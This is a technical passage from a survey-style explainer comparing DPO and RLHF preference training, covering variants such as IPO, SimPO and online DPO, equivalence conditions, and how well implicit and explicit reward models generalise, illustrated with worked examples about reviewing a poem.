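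Lambert's description of β as explicitly setting the distance between the policy and the reference model is accurate when the labels contain enough disagreement to give the loss a finite minimum. Otherwise, *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) argues that β can slow the policy's change during training but can't alter the policy that training approaches.

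Fisch and colleagues also show how this problem combines with displacement. If no response appears in more than one pair and the policy is flexible enough, the loss reaches its minimum whenever every rejected response has zero probability and every chosen response has more than zero. A policy can meet this condition while almost never producing any chosen response. In a simplified model that only counts words, they prove that DPO moves probability towards text that repeats the word that most distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one. For the poem, that might be a review that only repeats "wonderful".

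A reward model trained on the same one-sided labels has the same infinite optimum, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids the same failure because the reward model never reaches that optimum. Trainers regularise it or stop early, so its scores stay finite. If it scores the gushing review 2 points above the list of faults, the KL penalty can counterbalance that gap, and β works as intended. On this account, a separate reward model helps partly because it fits the labels imperfectly. DPO trainers also stop early, so a typical run ends well before the gap becomes infinite.

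### A bounded target, or an explicit reward model after all

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' own remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO). As *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) presents it, IPO keeps the RLHF objective but changes the reward to the probability that a response would beat one drawn from the reference model. A probability can't exceed 1, so the reward can't outgrow the KL penalty. The resulting loss is

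(log(π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)) − log(π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)) − 1/(2β))².

The IPO loss is zero when the implicit reward gap, β times the difference in log-ratios, is exactly 1/2, and it rises again if the gap grows further. Suppose two responses start out equally probable and one is always preferred. IPO gives the preferred response a probability of 62% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1, while DPO pushes its probability towards 100% at both values of β.

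The fixed target has drawbacks. According to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), it strengthens the signal from pairs where the true difference is small and weakens it where the difference is large. Fisch and colleagues found that adding a comparison consistent with the existing ranking can also reduce the separation between responses. If the mixed review beats the list of faults and the gushing review beats the mixed one, IPO separates the gushing review from the list of faults by twice the target. Adding a direct comparison in which the gushing review beats the list of faults should increase confidence in the ranking, but it shrinks the separation to four thirds of the target.

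IPO doesn't prevent displacement either, since it controls only the ratio between the two responses, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes. Razin and colleagues observed displacement under IPO as well. IPO's better theory also hasn't brought better benchmark results. In Meng and colleagues' tests with the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral, IPO's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, was 11.8%, compared with 15.1% for DPO.

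Fisch and colleagues use an explicit reward model but no reinforcement learning, in a method they call distillation. They first train the reward model on the preference pairs, then train the policy to minimise the squared error between its implicit reward gaps and the reward model's gaps. If the reward model scores the gushing review 1 point above the mixed one, the policy's target gap is 1, however one-sided the labels were. IPO is the special case in which the target gap is the same for every pair. The reward model can be much larger than the policy, can score unlabelled pairs, and can do all its scoring before the policy's training begins.

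The researchers tested distillation on summaries of Reddit posts, using training sets in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time. A separate "oracle" reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. Distilled policies beat both DPO and IPO when the longer summary won half the time or less, and distillation from a single reward model also beat both when the longer summary won more than 60% of the time. Where shorter summaries won more often, the best method was generally distillation from an ensemble of five reward models with different length biases. The researchers built that ensemble knowing that length was the problem, which a developer often wouldn't know. On a dialogue dataset to which they had added no bias, the ensemble version beat the SFT model 65.8% of the time, slightly more than DPO's 64.2%.

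Distillation uses a separate evaluator, as RLHF does, but a fixed set of responses, as DPO does. Comparing it with both methods can therefore help show which of these two features matters.

### SimPO and online DPO

Among DPO's many other variants, SimPO drops the reference model, and online DPO drops the fixed set of responses.

| | IPO | SimPO | Online DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score for a response | β × log-ratio to the reference model | β × average log-probability per token | β × log-ratio to the reference model |
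| Gap the loss favours | Exactly 1/2 | At least a margin γ, and wider is always better | Wider is always better, unless labels conflict |
| Source of responses | Fixed set | Fixed set | The current policy |
| When an evaluator labels them | Before training | Before training | During training |

Meng and colleagues designed SimPO to score responses using the model's own probabilities, without a reference model, because a deployed model generates text that way. SimPO divides a response's total log-probability by its length because longer responses have lower totals. Without the division, the model drifted towards long, poor answers. SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), dropping the reference model saves 70 to 140 gigabytes of memory for a model with 70 billion parameters, but gives the policy more freedom to drift or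 collapse. Meng and colleagues report that the KL divergence stayed low in practice, which they attribute partly to small learning rates and varied data.

In online DPO, each training step begins with the current policy writing two responses to a prompt. An evaluator picks the better one, and the policy is then trained on that pair with the ordinary DPO loss. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a large language model as the evaluator, showing it each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position. A reward model can also be the evaluator, although Guo and colleagues note that it was trained on older responses and may be less reliable on new ones. If the policy drifts towards unwanted behaviour, such as complying with unsafe requests, those responses appear in the new pairs, where the evaluator can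 reject them.

Human raters preferred online DPO's summaries to offline DPO's in 64% of comparisons and the offline ones in 8%, with the rest tied. The gap was also large for helpfulness (59% to 20%) and harmlessness (60% to 4%). Fresh responses may not explain the whole gap, because the offline runs used stored human labels and the online runs used labels from a model much larger than the policy. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Direct Advantage Regression* that a later method, which replaces the evaluator's choice between two responses with a numerical score, did better still.

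Online DPO has no trained reward model, but the policy depends heavily on an outside evaluator's preferences. When Guo and colleagues changed the evaluator's instructions to favour shorter responses, the policy's average response shrank from about 120 tokens to about 40.

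## When the two methods should produce the same model, and when they should not

DPO and RLHF gave the same probabilities for the three reviews of the poem, but that example let the policy take any form, which no real network can do. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result and sets out what it requires.

### The equivalence theorem

The theorem compares the set of reward functions that the reward model can represent with the set of implicit rewards that the policy network can represent. If the two sets are the same and both methods optimise exactly, RLHF and DPO produce the same policy. The version with a reference model also requires that the policy network can represent the policy with the lowest DPO loss among all possible policies.

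Both methods fit Bradley–Terry scores to the same pairs and choose from the same candidate score functions, so they find the same scores. In DPO, these scores are already the implicit reward of a policy, so training is finished. RLHF still has to use reinforcement learning to find the policy that maximises the score minus the KL penalty. This is the same policy that DPO found, because the learned scores are its implicit reward and the network can represent it.

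This holds no matter how few pairs there are or which responses they cover. With little data, several policies may fit equally well, like the two policies with the same DPO loss in the likelihood displacement example. The methods then share the same set of optima, but two training runs could still reach different ones.

Swamy and colleagues also use information theory to support the earlier point that a reward model can't add to the raters' opinions. According to the data-processing inequality, no calculation on a dataset can increase the information it carries about whatever produced it, and fitting a reward model is such a calculation. Scoring fresh responses adds nothing either, because the scores come from the same pairs. However, a reward model built from a different language model brings in information from that model's pretraining. The inequality also limits only how much information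 is available, not how easily training can use it, just as filling in extra squares of a Sudoku makes it easier to solve even if the original squares already determined the answer.

If the theorem's conditions held, a separate evaluator could not change what a model values. The two copies would give every response the same probability, so no behavioural test could tell them apart. Real training fails to meet these conditions in several ways, with different consequences.

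### A policy that cannot express the true reward

A language model has billions of weights but vastly more possible responses, so most reward functions are not the implicit reward of any policy it can represent. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO then fits the closest implicit reward available. In statistics, a misspecified model is one that can't match the truth whatever its settings. Which implicit reward is closest depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data, because DPO gives frequent pairs more weight.

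Their example has three responses, with rewards that fit the poem: 0 for listing the faults, 1 for the mixed review and 2 for the gushing one. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single adjustable weight, θ. Before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, the mixed review gets e^θ, the gushing review gets e^(−θ) and the list of faults gets 1. Apart from a shared constant, the implicit rewards are therefore βθ, −βθ and 0, so raising the score of either the mixed or the gushing review always lowers the score of the other.

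If nearly all the pairs compare the mixed review with the list of faults, DPO sets βθ to about 1, because raters' choices imply a gap of 1 between them. That value fits the common comparison but gives the gushing review, which raters like best, an implicit reward of −1. If nearly all the pairs compare the two kinds of praise instead, DPO sets βθ to about −0.5, and the gushing review gets the highest implicit reward. The table gives the resulting probabilities at β = 1.

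| Training | Lists the faults | Mixes praise and criticism | Calls it wonderful | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (reference model) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs mixed against faults | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally common | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 1.17 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs wonderful against mixed | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 1.20 |
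| RLHF with the true rewards | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 1.42 |

In the second row, DPO reverses the raters' order and leaves them worse off than no training would. Noise and poor optimisation aren't the cause, because the example assumes unlimited data, labels that follow the Bradley–Terry formula and an exact minimum of the loss. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference learning, describes a result that offline methods such as DPO need data covering the responses of every possible policy. Lack of coverage isn't the cause here either, because the reference model produces all three responses equally often.

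RLHF with accurate rewards can't leave the average reward below its starting point, because keeping the reference model is always an option and incurs no penalty. But it can still put some responses in the wrong order. In the last row, raters prefer the mixed review to the list of faults, yet the mixed review is rarer. RLHF has only one weight to adjust, and adjusting it to make the gushing review more common gets this comparison wrong.

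So the same raters, with the same opinions, could produce a flattering model or a restrained one, depending on which comparisons the trainer collected. A real language model is far more flexible than this policy, and the example doesn't show how large the effect would be in practice.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO, which adds an extra adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the training data when computing the loss. These numbers can represent the part of the raters' preferences that the policy can't. A penalty steers them towards combinations that wouldn't change the RLHF optimum. In this example, that means the two kinds of praise must have the same extra number. If that number is 1.5, the list of faults has 0 and βθ is −0.5, the totals are 1 for the mixed review, 2 for the gushing one and 0 for the list. All three comparisons now fit exactly,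 so how often each pair appears no longer matters.

The derivation assumes β is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference model. At β = 1, AuxDPO gives the same policy as the fourth row of the table, with an average reward of 1.20 compared with RLHF's 1.42. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. They compared AuxDPO with DPO and two DPO variants but not with RLHF, so it is unclear how far AuxDPO closes the gap between DPO and RLHF in practice.

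### Reward models and policies of different capacity

RLHF did better in the example only because its reward model could represent the true rewards. Suppose the reward model also had a single weight, s, and had to score the mixed review s, the gushing review −s and the list of faults 0. If most of the data compared the mixed review with the list, training would set s to 1. Reinforcement learning would then make the same mistake as DPO and set θ to 1. This follows from the equivalence theorem, because the two methods would have the same limitations.

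Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out which method performs better when the limitations differ. They assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, and judge each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy network can't represent the best policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. RLHF finds the best policy the network can represent, while DPO finds the policy that best fits the comparisons, which may be a different one. Online DPO can still do worse than RLHF, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its objective close to RLHF's.

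If the limitations are the other way round, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. Suppose the reward model has to give the gushing review and the mixed one the same score. With the original reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and pairs sampled from the reference model, it scores both about 1.33 above the list of faults. At β = 1, RLHF then gives the gushing review a probability of 0.32, whereas DPO reaches the true optimum of 0.53. RLHF does worse by the raters' standards, with a total of reward minus penalty of 0.93, compared with 1.03 for DPO. A poet who wanted honest feedback might still prefer the RLHF model, because it gushes less often.

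When the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions, but not the true one, RLHF and ordinary DPO perform equally well. Online DPO can outperform both because it draws its pairs from the current policy and so fits the comparisons relevant to what the policy now writes. If the reward model and the policy can represent different sets of reward functions, either RLHF or ordinary DPO can perform better, even when the reward model can represent every function that the policy can, and others.

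In practice, reward models are often smaller than policies. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and a policy with up to 175 billion. Shi and colleagues argue that this difference in parameter counts is misleading as evidence for DPO, because the policy has the harder task. A reward model only has to judge a finished response, whereas a policy chooses one token at a time, so its probability for each token has to reflect the rewards of all the ways the response might continue.

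A example using two-word reviews shows why this is harder. The first word is "Truly" or "Rather", with equal probability under the reference model, and the second is "wonderful" or "weak". Raters care only about the second word, so "wonderful" earns a reward of 2 and "weak" earns 0, whichever word comes first. The reference model follows "Truly" with "wonderful" 90% of the time and "Rather" with "wonderful" 10% of the time. At β = 1, the optimal policy starts with "Truly" 80% of the time, even though the first word has no effect on the reward. A reward model can ignore the first word, but a policy trained by DPO has to learn how much to favour each opening, which depends on the reference model's probabilities as well as the raters' preferences.

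Shi and colleagues tested their predictions with GPT-2 Large, an old 774-million-parameter model, treating an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and scalar head. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, and worse when only the reward model was weak. It also did worse when both were weak, which they attribute to the reward model being weaker than the policy. These results fit the theory, but the researchers created the weaknesses deliberately, and it is hard to know which case describes a large modern model.

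In all these cases, DPO's policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, and RLHF's policy is the best available for its explicit reward. So with exact optimisation, a separate evaluator can change a model's values only if the evaluator's scores differ from the implicit reward that DPO would have learned from the same pairs.

### Limited data

The two sets of scores may well differ when preference pairs are scarce. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) derives error bounds for a simplified setting. Rewards are weighted sums of d_R numerical features of a response, and the policy's log-probabilities are weighted sums of another set of d_P features, apart from a normalising constant. With n preference pairs, the bound on the error from limited data is √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the trainer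 sets β to √(d_P/n), DPO's bound becomes √(d_P/n). DPO's bound is then ten times RLHF's if the policy has 100 times as many features as the reward.

Nika and colleagues also consider the case where no weighted sum of the features can match the true reward. RLHF then has an extra error that more data can't remove, while lowering β can reduce DPO's extra error. This agrees with the finding that DPO has the advantage when the reward model is too limited. But lowering β also increases DPO's error from limited data, so the benefit depends on having enough preference pairs.

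These bounds favour RLHF only if the reward has fewer features than the policy. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which RLHF needs less data even though the reward model and the policy have the same number of features and can both represent the truth. As in the "Truly wonderful" example, a response has two tokens. The reward for the first token depends on only k of its d features, where k is much smaller than d, so RLHF can look for a reward model in which most weights are zero. This doesn't work for the policy, because its first-token probabilities also have to account for what the reference model tends to write next, which can involve all d features.

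The average squared error in the reward gaps is then at most about k log(d)/n for the reward model and at least about d/n for DPO. With 1,000 features (d), of which 10 matter (k), and a million pairs (n), these bounds are roughly 0.00007 and 0.001 if we ignore constants, so they differ by a factor of about 14.

The advantage shrinks as more features matter. Shi and colleagues cite measurements in which a reward model performed well using between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. At those proportions, with 1,000 features, the same formulas give a difference of only a factor of about 2 to 3.5.

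The proof also relies on a fitting method that directly limits the number of non-zero weights, which is generally impractical with many features. For a practical alternative, the researchers prove only that the error is at most about √(k log(d)/n). In the example, this limit is 0.008, which is larger than DPO's 0.001. Since the lower limit on DPO's error applies only when n is at least about d², the construction doesn't prove that the practical method has a lower error than DPO. The construction also covers only two tokens and treats the weights for the second as known.

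Ordinary reward models are trained without an explicit search for sparse solutions. Swamy and colleagues suggest that this search may be unnecessary, because neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions. On this hypothesis, fitting a reward model narrows the search to simple rewards, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that is optimal for one of them. DPO has to search among all policies, including those that are not optimal for any simple reward. The advantage of using a reward model should disappear with unlimited data, and on tasks where judging a response is as hard as writing one. Their experiments support the hypothesis for summarisation.

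A preference for simple rewards helps only if the raters' real standard is simple. In the three public datasets described earlier, raters favoured validation more strongly when the user's claims were valid. A reward model that learned the simpler rule "validation is good" from a small sample would misjudge responses to invalid claims, and RLHF would train the policy on that mistake. The theory gives no reason to expect the method that learns faster to produce the less flattering model.

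### A reference model that strongly favours the rejected response

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence has another hidden condition. The closed-form optimum implies that

log(π*(y_c|x)/π*(y_r|x)) = log(π_ref(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)) + (r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))/β.

If the reference model gives the rejected response a high enough probability relative to the chosen one, the right-hand side is negative, and the optimal RLHF model still produces the rejected response more often. Yang and colleagues contend that the two methods then have fundamentally different objectives. Under RLHF, the rejected response is a reasonable compromise with the KL penalty, while DPO keeps pushing the chosen response up. According to their theorem, the methods are equivalent if and only if the right-hand side is positive for every pair in the data.

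We can test this with β set to 1 and a prompt that has only two responses, praise and criticism. The reward for praise is 1 higher than the reward for criticism, so 73% of raters prefer praise. If the reference model praises half the time, the right-hand side is 0 + 1 = 1 and the condition holds. If it praises only 5% of the time, the right-hand side is −2.94 + 1 = −1.94 and the condition fails. The table compares RLHF, using the true reward, with DPO trained on two kinds of label.

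| Reference model's praise | Condition | Labels favouring praise | Praise after RLHF | Praise after DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Holds | 73 of 100 | 73% | 73% |
| 50% | Holds | All | 73% | Approaches 100% |
| 5% | Fails | 73 of 100 | 13% | 13% |
| 5% | Fails | All | 13% | Approaches 100% |

Whether or not the condition holds, the two methods produce the same model when the labels reflect the raters' real disagreement, and different models when every label favours praise. The difference therefore comes from one-sided labels, the problem that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identified, and not from the reference model.

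The proof has a gap at the same point. To show that the methods differ when the condition fails, Yang and colleagues take the RLHF optimum, shift some probability towards the chosen response and show that the DPO loss falls. But they count only labels that favour the chosen response, leaving out the 27 raters who disagreed. Their calculation never uses the assumption that the condition fails, so it would also wrongly imply that the methods differ when the condition holds. In an appendix, they accept that DPO's algebraic substitution is valid whether or not the condition holds.

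A model that starts with a strong habit may largely keep it under both methods. In the earlier example, DPO ranked a pair correctly but the policy still favoured the rejected response, and the same can happen in RLHF. Yang and colleagues are still right that DPO can slow down before it overcomes the habit. In the last row of the table, the weight on each update has dropped from 0.5 to 0.05 by the time the model gives praise in half its responses.

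They report that the condition failed for 45.5% of pairs with Llama 3 8B Instruct at β = 0.1. The average reward difference divided by β was 0.20, so the reward difference itself was about 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that would mean raters preferred the chosen response 50.5% of the time. The scores were probably on a different scale from the one the formula assumes, which would make the condition appear to fail more often. Response length may also matter, because these log-probabilities aren't corrected for it.

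The proposed remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), requires a larger gap from pairs whose responses are improbable under the reference model. Yang and colleagues tested it on reference models that they had deliberately made worse by fine-tuning them on rejected responses. When they used a fifth of the data for this fine-tuning, CPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 27.6%, compared with 17.2% for DPO. With the ordinary reference model, the difference was much smaller (26.6% for CPO and 25.1% for DPO). CPO adds a term to the RLHF objective, so its success is evidence that a different objective can help when the reference model is poor, not that DPO and ordinary RLHF have different optima.

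### Conditions and predicted differences

In this table, "better" means a higher true reward after subtracting the KL penalty, except in the row on limited data, where it means a more accurate estimate of the raters' rewards. Neither measure covers how a model behaves on unfamiliar prompts or what goals it pursues.

| Condition | Predicted difference | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact optimisation, and both networks can represent the same reward functions, including the truth | None | Swamy and colleagues |
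| Reward model can represent the true reward, but the policy can't represent the best policy | RLHF is at least as good, and DPO's result depends on how often each pair appears | Shi and colleagues; Gopalan and colleagues |
| Policy can represent the best policy, but the reward model can't represent the true reward | DPO is at least as good | Shi and colleagues |
| Neither can represent the truth, but both can represent the same reward functions | RLHF and offline DPO tie, and online DPO can beat both | Shi and colleagues |
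| Neither can represent the truth, and they can represent different reward functions | Either may be better | Shi and colleagues |
| Few pairs and a simple true reward | RLHF's reward estimate is better, if its reward model finds the simple solution | Shi and colleagues; Swamy and colleagues |
| Reference model strongly favours the rejected response, and labels reflect real disagreement | None, and both may keep favouring the rejected response | Worked example above, contrary to Yang and colleagues |
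| Every label for a pair agrees, and the reward model's scores stay finite | DPO moves further from the reference model | Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues |

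## How well explicit and implicit reward models judge new responses

In theory, a separate evaluator matters only if it scores responses differently from DPO's implicit reward. Researchers can check this before using either to train anything. They give both evaluators pairs of responses that were not in the training data and measure the percentage of pairs in which each one scores the chosen response higher. This is the evaluator's ranking accuracy, and guessing would get 50%.

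Computing a DPO model's implicit reward requires the right reference model. *RewardBench* (2024), an early benchmark for reward models, reports that substituting a similar but different model cut accuracy to about the level of guessing.

### Unfamiliar datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, made the first systematic comparison of explicit and implicit reward models. They trained Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B both as explicit reward models and with DPO, using pairs from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena or UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 chose between the responses. They tested each evaluator on held-out pairs from the dataset it was trained on and on five other datasets, and repeated everything with three random seeds.

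On held-out pairs from the training dataset, both kinds of evaluator averaged about 77% accuracy. On unfamiliar datasets, the explicit reward models averaged 66.3% and the implicit rewards 63.5%. Lin and colleagues put the largest drop at 7 points. The explicit reward model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons on familiar data and in over 90% on unfamiliar data. An implicit reward that did better on familiar data could still do worse on unfamiliar data. With Gemma-7B trained on HH-RLHF, the implicit reward scored 75.3% on held-out pairs and the explicit model 71.7%, but on other datasets the implicit reward scored 66.3% and the explicit model 68.3%.

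Unfamiliar datasets differ in both their prompts and their responses, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately with Gemma-2B. They changed the prompts by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles. They changed the responses by having a different model, Llama 3 8B, answer UltraFeedback's prompts. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit reward model in both tests.

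There were exceptions. When Gemma-2B was trained on Chatbot Arena, its implicit reward was about a point more accurate than the explicit reward model on two of the five unfamiliar datasets, and nearly four points more accurate on RewardBench. *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests whether reward models notice subtle errors and ignore style, found that DPO models were more accurate overall than explicit reward models trained on the same preference data. In *RMGAP* (2026), a DPO version of Llama 3.1 8B ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 62% to 70% for several explicit reward models of similar size, but those models had different training data.

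### New wording and new subjects

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the gap. Lin and colleagues had tuned the training settings separately for each method, so their explicit reward models went through the data once and their DPO models twice. Razin and colleagues used the same pairs, loss, starting model and number of passes for both, so that only the way of computing the score differed. They trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, with three random seeds each.

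GPT-4.1 then paraphrased the held-out responses or translated them into French or Spanish. This changes the wording but should preserve the meaning and therefore the correct ranking. Other tests changed the subject to mathematics or code. The table gives each evaluator's average accuracy and the percentage of the 18 comparisons it won, counting differences of up to one point as ties.

| Test responses | Explicit wins | Ties | Implicit wins | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
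| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 100% | 0% | 0% | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 100% | 0% | 0% | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 72.2% | 16.7% | 11.1% | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 88.9% | 11.1% | 0% | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 22.2% | 0% | 77.8% | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 38.9% | 22.2% | 38.9% | 59.4% | 59.3% |
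| Code (RewardBench) | 0% | 27.8% | 72.2% | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit reward model was better at ranking reworded chat responses, while the implicit reward was as good or better when the subject changed. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust to changes of wording. The chat results support this less clearly than the win rates suggest, because paraphrasing lowered the two evaluators' accuracy by about the same amount (6.5 and 6.7 points) and translation lowered the explicit reward model's accuracy more. Most of the gap was already present on the held-out responses in their original wording. Razin and colleagues answer that these responses already test a change of wording, since they resemble the training responses in content but use different words.

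Training on mathematics gave a clearer result. After 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, both types of evaluator scored about 97% on held-out pairs. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which Razin and colleagues treat as the same subject in different wording, the explicit reward models scored 98.8% and the implicit rewards 51.5%. On code, the implicit rewards again scored higher, with 74.0% against 60.4%. Nobody has explained why, and Razin and colleagues leave the question to future work.

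The size of the gap may depend on the amount of training data. Explicit reward models trained on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs led by more than ten points on held-out pairs. Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 pairs, and their explicit reward models led by less than three points with either Gemma model and not at all with Mistral. The two studies used different models and settings, so the comparison is only suggestive.

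### Why wording matters more to an implicit reward

To find the cause, Razin and colleagues work out how a training step on one preference pair changes the score of some other response. They simplify by freezing the hidden states and training only the last layer. For an explicit reward model, the change in the new response's score is

η × g × ⟨h_new, h_c − h_r⟩.

Here η is the learning rate and g is the weight on the pair, which is larger when the model ranks that pair wrongly. The hidden states at the end of the new, chosen and rejected responses are h_new, h_c and h_r. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when the new response's hidden state is more closely aligned with the chosen response's than with the rejected one's. The formula uses hidden states rather than individual words, and hidden states tend to reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen response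 should gain score along with it.

The corresponding formula for an implicit reward compares every token of the new response with every token of the training responses. Each comparison has a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves. When a token in the new response matches one in the chosen response, the coefficient is positive, and the new response's reward rises if the two tokens appear in similar contexts. When the tokens differ, the coefficient can be negative, especially if each would have been a likely choice in the other's place, as synonyms often would. The probabilities at each position must add up to one, so making one word more likely takes probability from its synonyms.

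Suppose raters preferred the two-word review "Truly wonderful" to "Rather weak", and the test pair is "Really superb" and "Somewhat feeble". The reference model starts with "Truly", "Really", "Rather" or "Somewhat", each a quarter of the time. After "Truly" or "Really" it continues with "wonderful" or "superb" equally often, and after "Rather" or "Somewhat" it continues with "weak" or "feeble" equally often. It treats "Truly" and "Really" as the same context, and does the same with "Rather" and "Somewhat".

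Suppose DPO multiplies the relative weight of "Truly" by e, about 2.7, and divides that of "Rather" by e. After rescaling, "Truly" has a probability of 0.53, "Rather" 0.07, and the other two openings 0.20 each. If DPO likewise multiplies the weight of "wonderful" by e and divides that of "weak" by e, "wonderful" rises to 0.73 after a positive opening, leaving 0.27 for "superb". After a negative opening, "weak" falls to 0.27 and "feeble" rises to 0.73.

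Suppose the explicit reward model's hidden state measures how favourable each review is, with values of 1, −1, 0.9 and −0.8 in the order of the table, and that training gives the scalar head a weight of 1.5.

| Review | Reference probability | Probability after DPO | Implicit reward (β = 1) | Explicit reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Truly wonderful" (chosen) | 0.125 | 0.391 | 1.14 | 1.50 |
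| "Rather weak" (rejected) | 0.125 | 0.019 | −1.86 | −1.50 |
| "Really superb" | 0.125 | 0.053 | −0.86 | 1.35 |
| "Somewhat feeble" | 0.125 | 0.144 | 0.14 | −1.20 |

Both evaluators separate the training pair by 3 points. The explicit reward model also ranks the paraphrases correctly, but the implicit reward model scores "Somewhat feeble" one point higher than "Really superb".

Razin and colleagues produced the same reversal in real models. They trained four small models on prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen answers expressed agreement, as in "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected ones expressed disagreement, as in "My judgement: no". Both kinds of reward model ranked these answers perfectly, including on new prompts. The researchers then tested paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit reward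 models still scored 100%, while the implicit rewards scored about 2%. An evaluator that had learned nothing about the new wording would have scored about 50%, so training had made the implicit rewards favour disagreement in the paraphrased answers. All the layers were trainable, so the effect doesn't depend on freezing the hidden states.

The explicit reward model's success depends on its starting model. Razin and colleagues prove that, with frozen hidden states and one-token responses, an implicit reward model's accuracy is exactly 50% on pairs of responses absent from the training data, however long it trains. An explicit reward model will eventually rank such a pair correctly if the hidden states already separate the two responses in the same direction as the training pairs. In the agreement experiment, before any reward training, the hidden states already separated every paraphrased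 pair this way in the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them in the base models.

One possible explanation for the weakness of implicit rewards is that a DPO model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them, but a model's implicit reward learned to identify valid routes through a graph even though the model couldn't produce one. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward didn't close the gap with explicit rewards, and neither did basing the explicit score on the hidden states at every token. A generative reward model that answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a response is correct also handled paraphrases well, even though it uses the language model's ordinary output layer. The weakness therefore seems to come from using the response's own probability as its score.

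### From ranking accuracy to values

These results bear on whether an evaluator learns to prefer a meaning or a wording. If raters like praise, an explicit reward model is more likely to learn to reward praise in general, whereas an implicit reward may partly learn to reward the particular words that raters saw. Generalising in this way can be a disadvantage if the raters' liking for praise is a bias, because the explicit reward model will also reward flattery in words that no rater saw.

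A policy can behave as raters wanted even when its implicit reward ranks paraphrases backwards. The DPO policy in the example opens with "Truly" or "Really", and so praises the poem, in 73% of its reviews, up from 50% before training. The paraphrase test measures how the probabilities of two particular wordings have changed, while a user sees whatever the policy writes most often. The findings may still shed light on why RLHF often does much better than DPO, as Razin says in talk slides that share the paper's title.

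Ranking accuracy is also an unreliable guide to how well an explicit reward model will train a policy. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), one group of eight reward models had accuracies from 55.5% to 68.5%, but the policies trained on them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the least accurate reward model produced the best policy. *R-Align* (2026) compared generative reward models with accuracies of 73% to 76% and found a correlation of only 0.37 between accuracy and the trained policy's performance. The correlation was 0.95 for a measure that also accounted for the reward model's reasoning.

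The choice of test pairs matters too. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compares policies trained with 17 reward models. The reward models' accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' performance, while their accuracy on the paper's own benchmark explained more than 60%.

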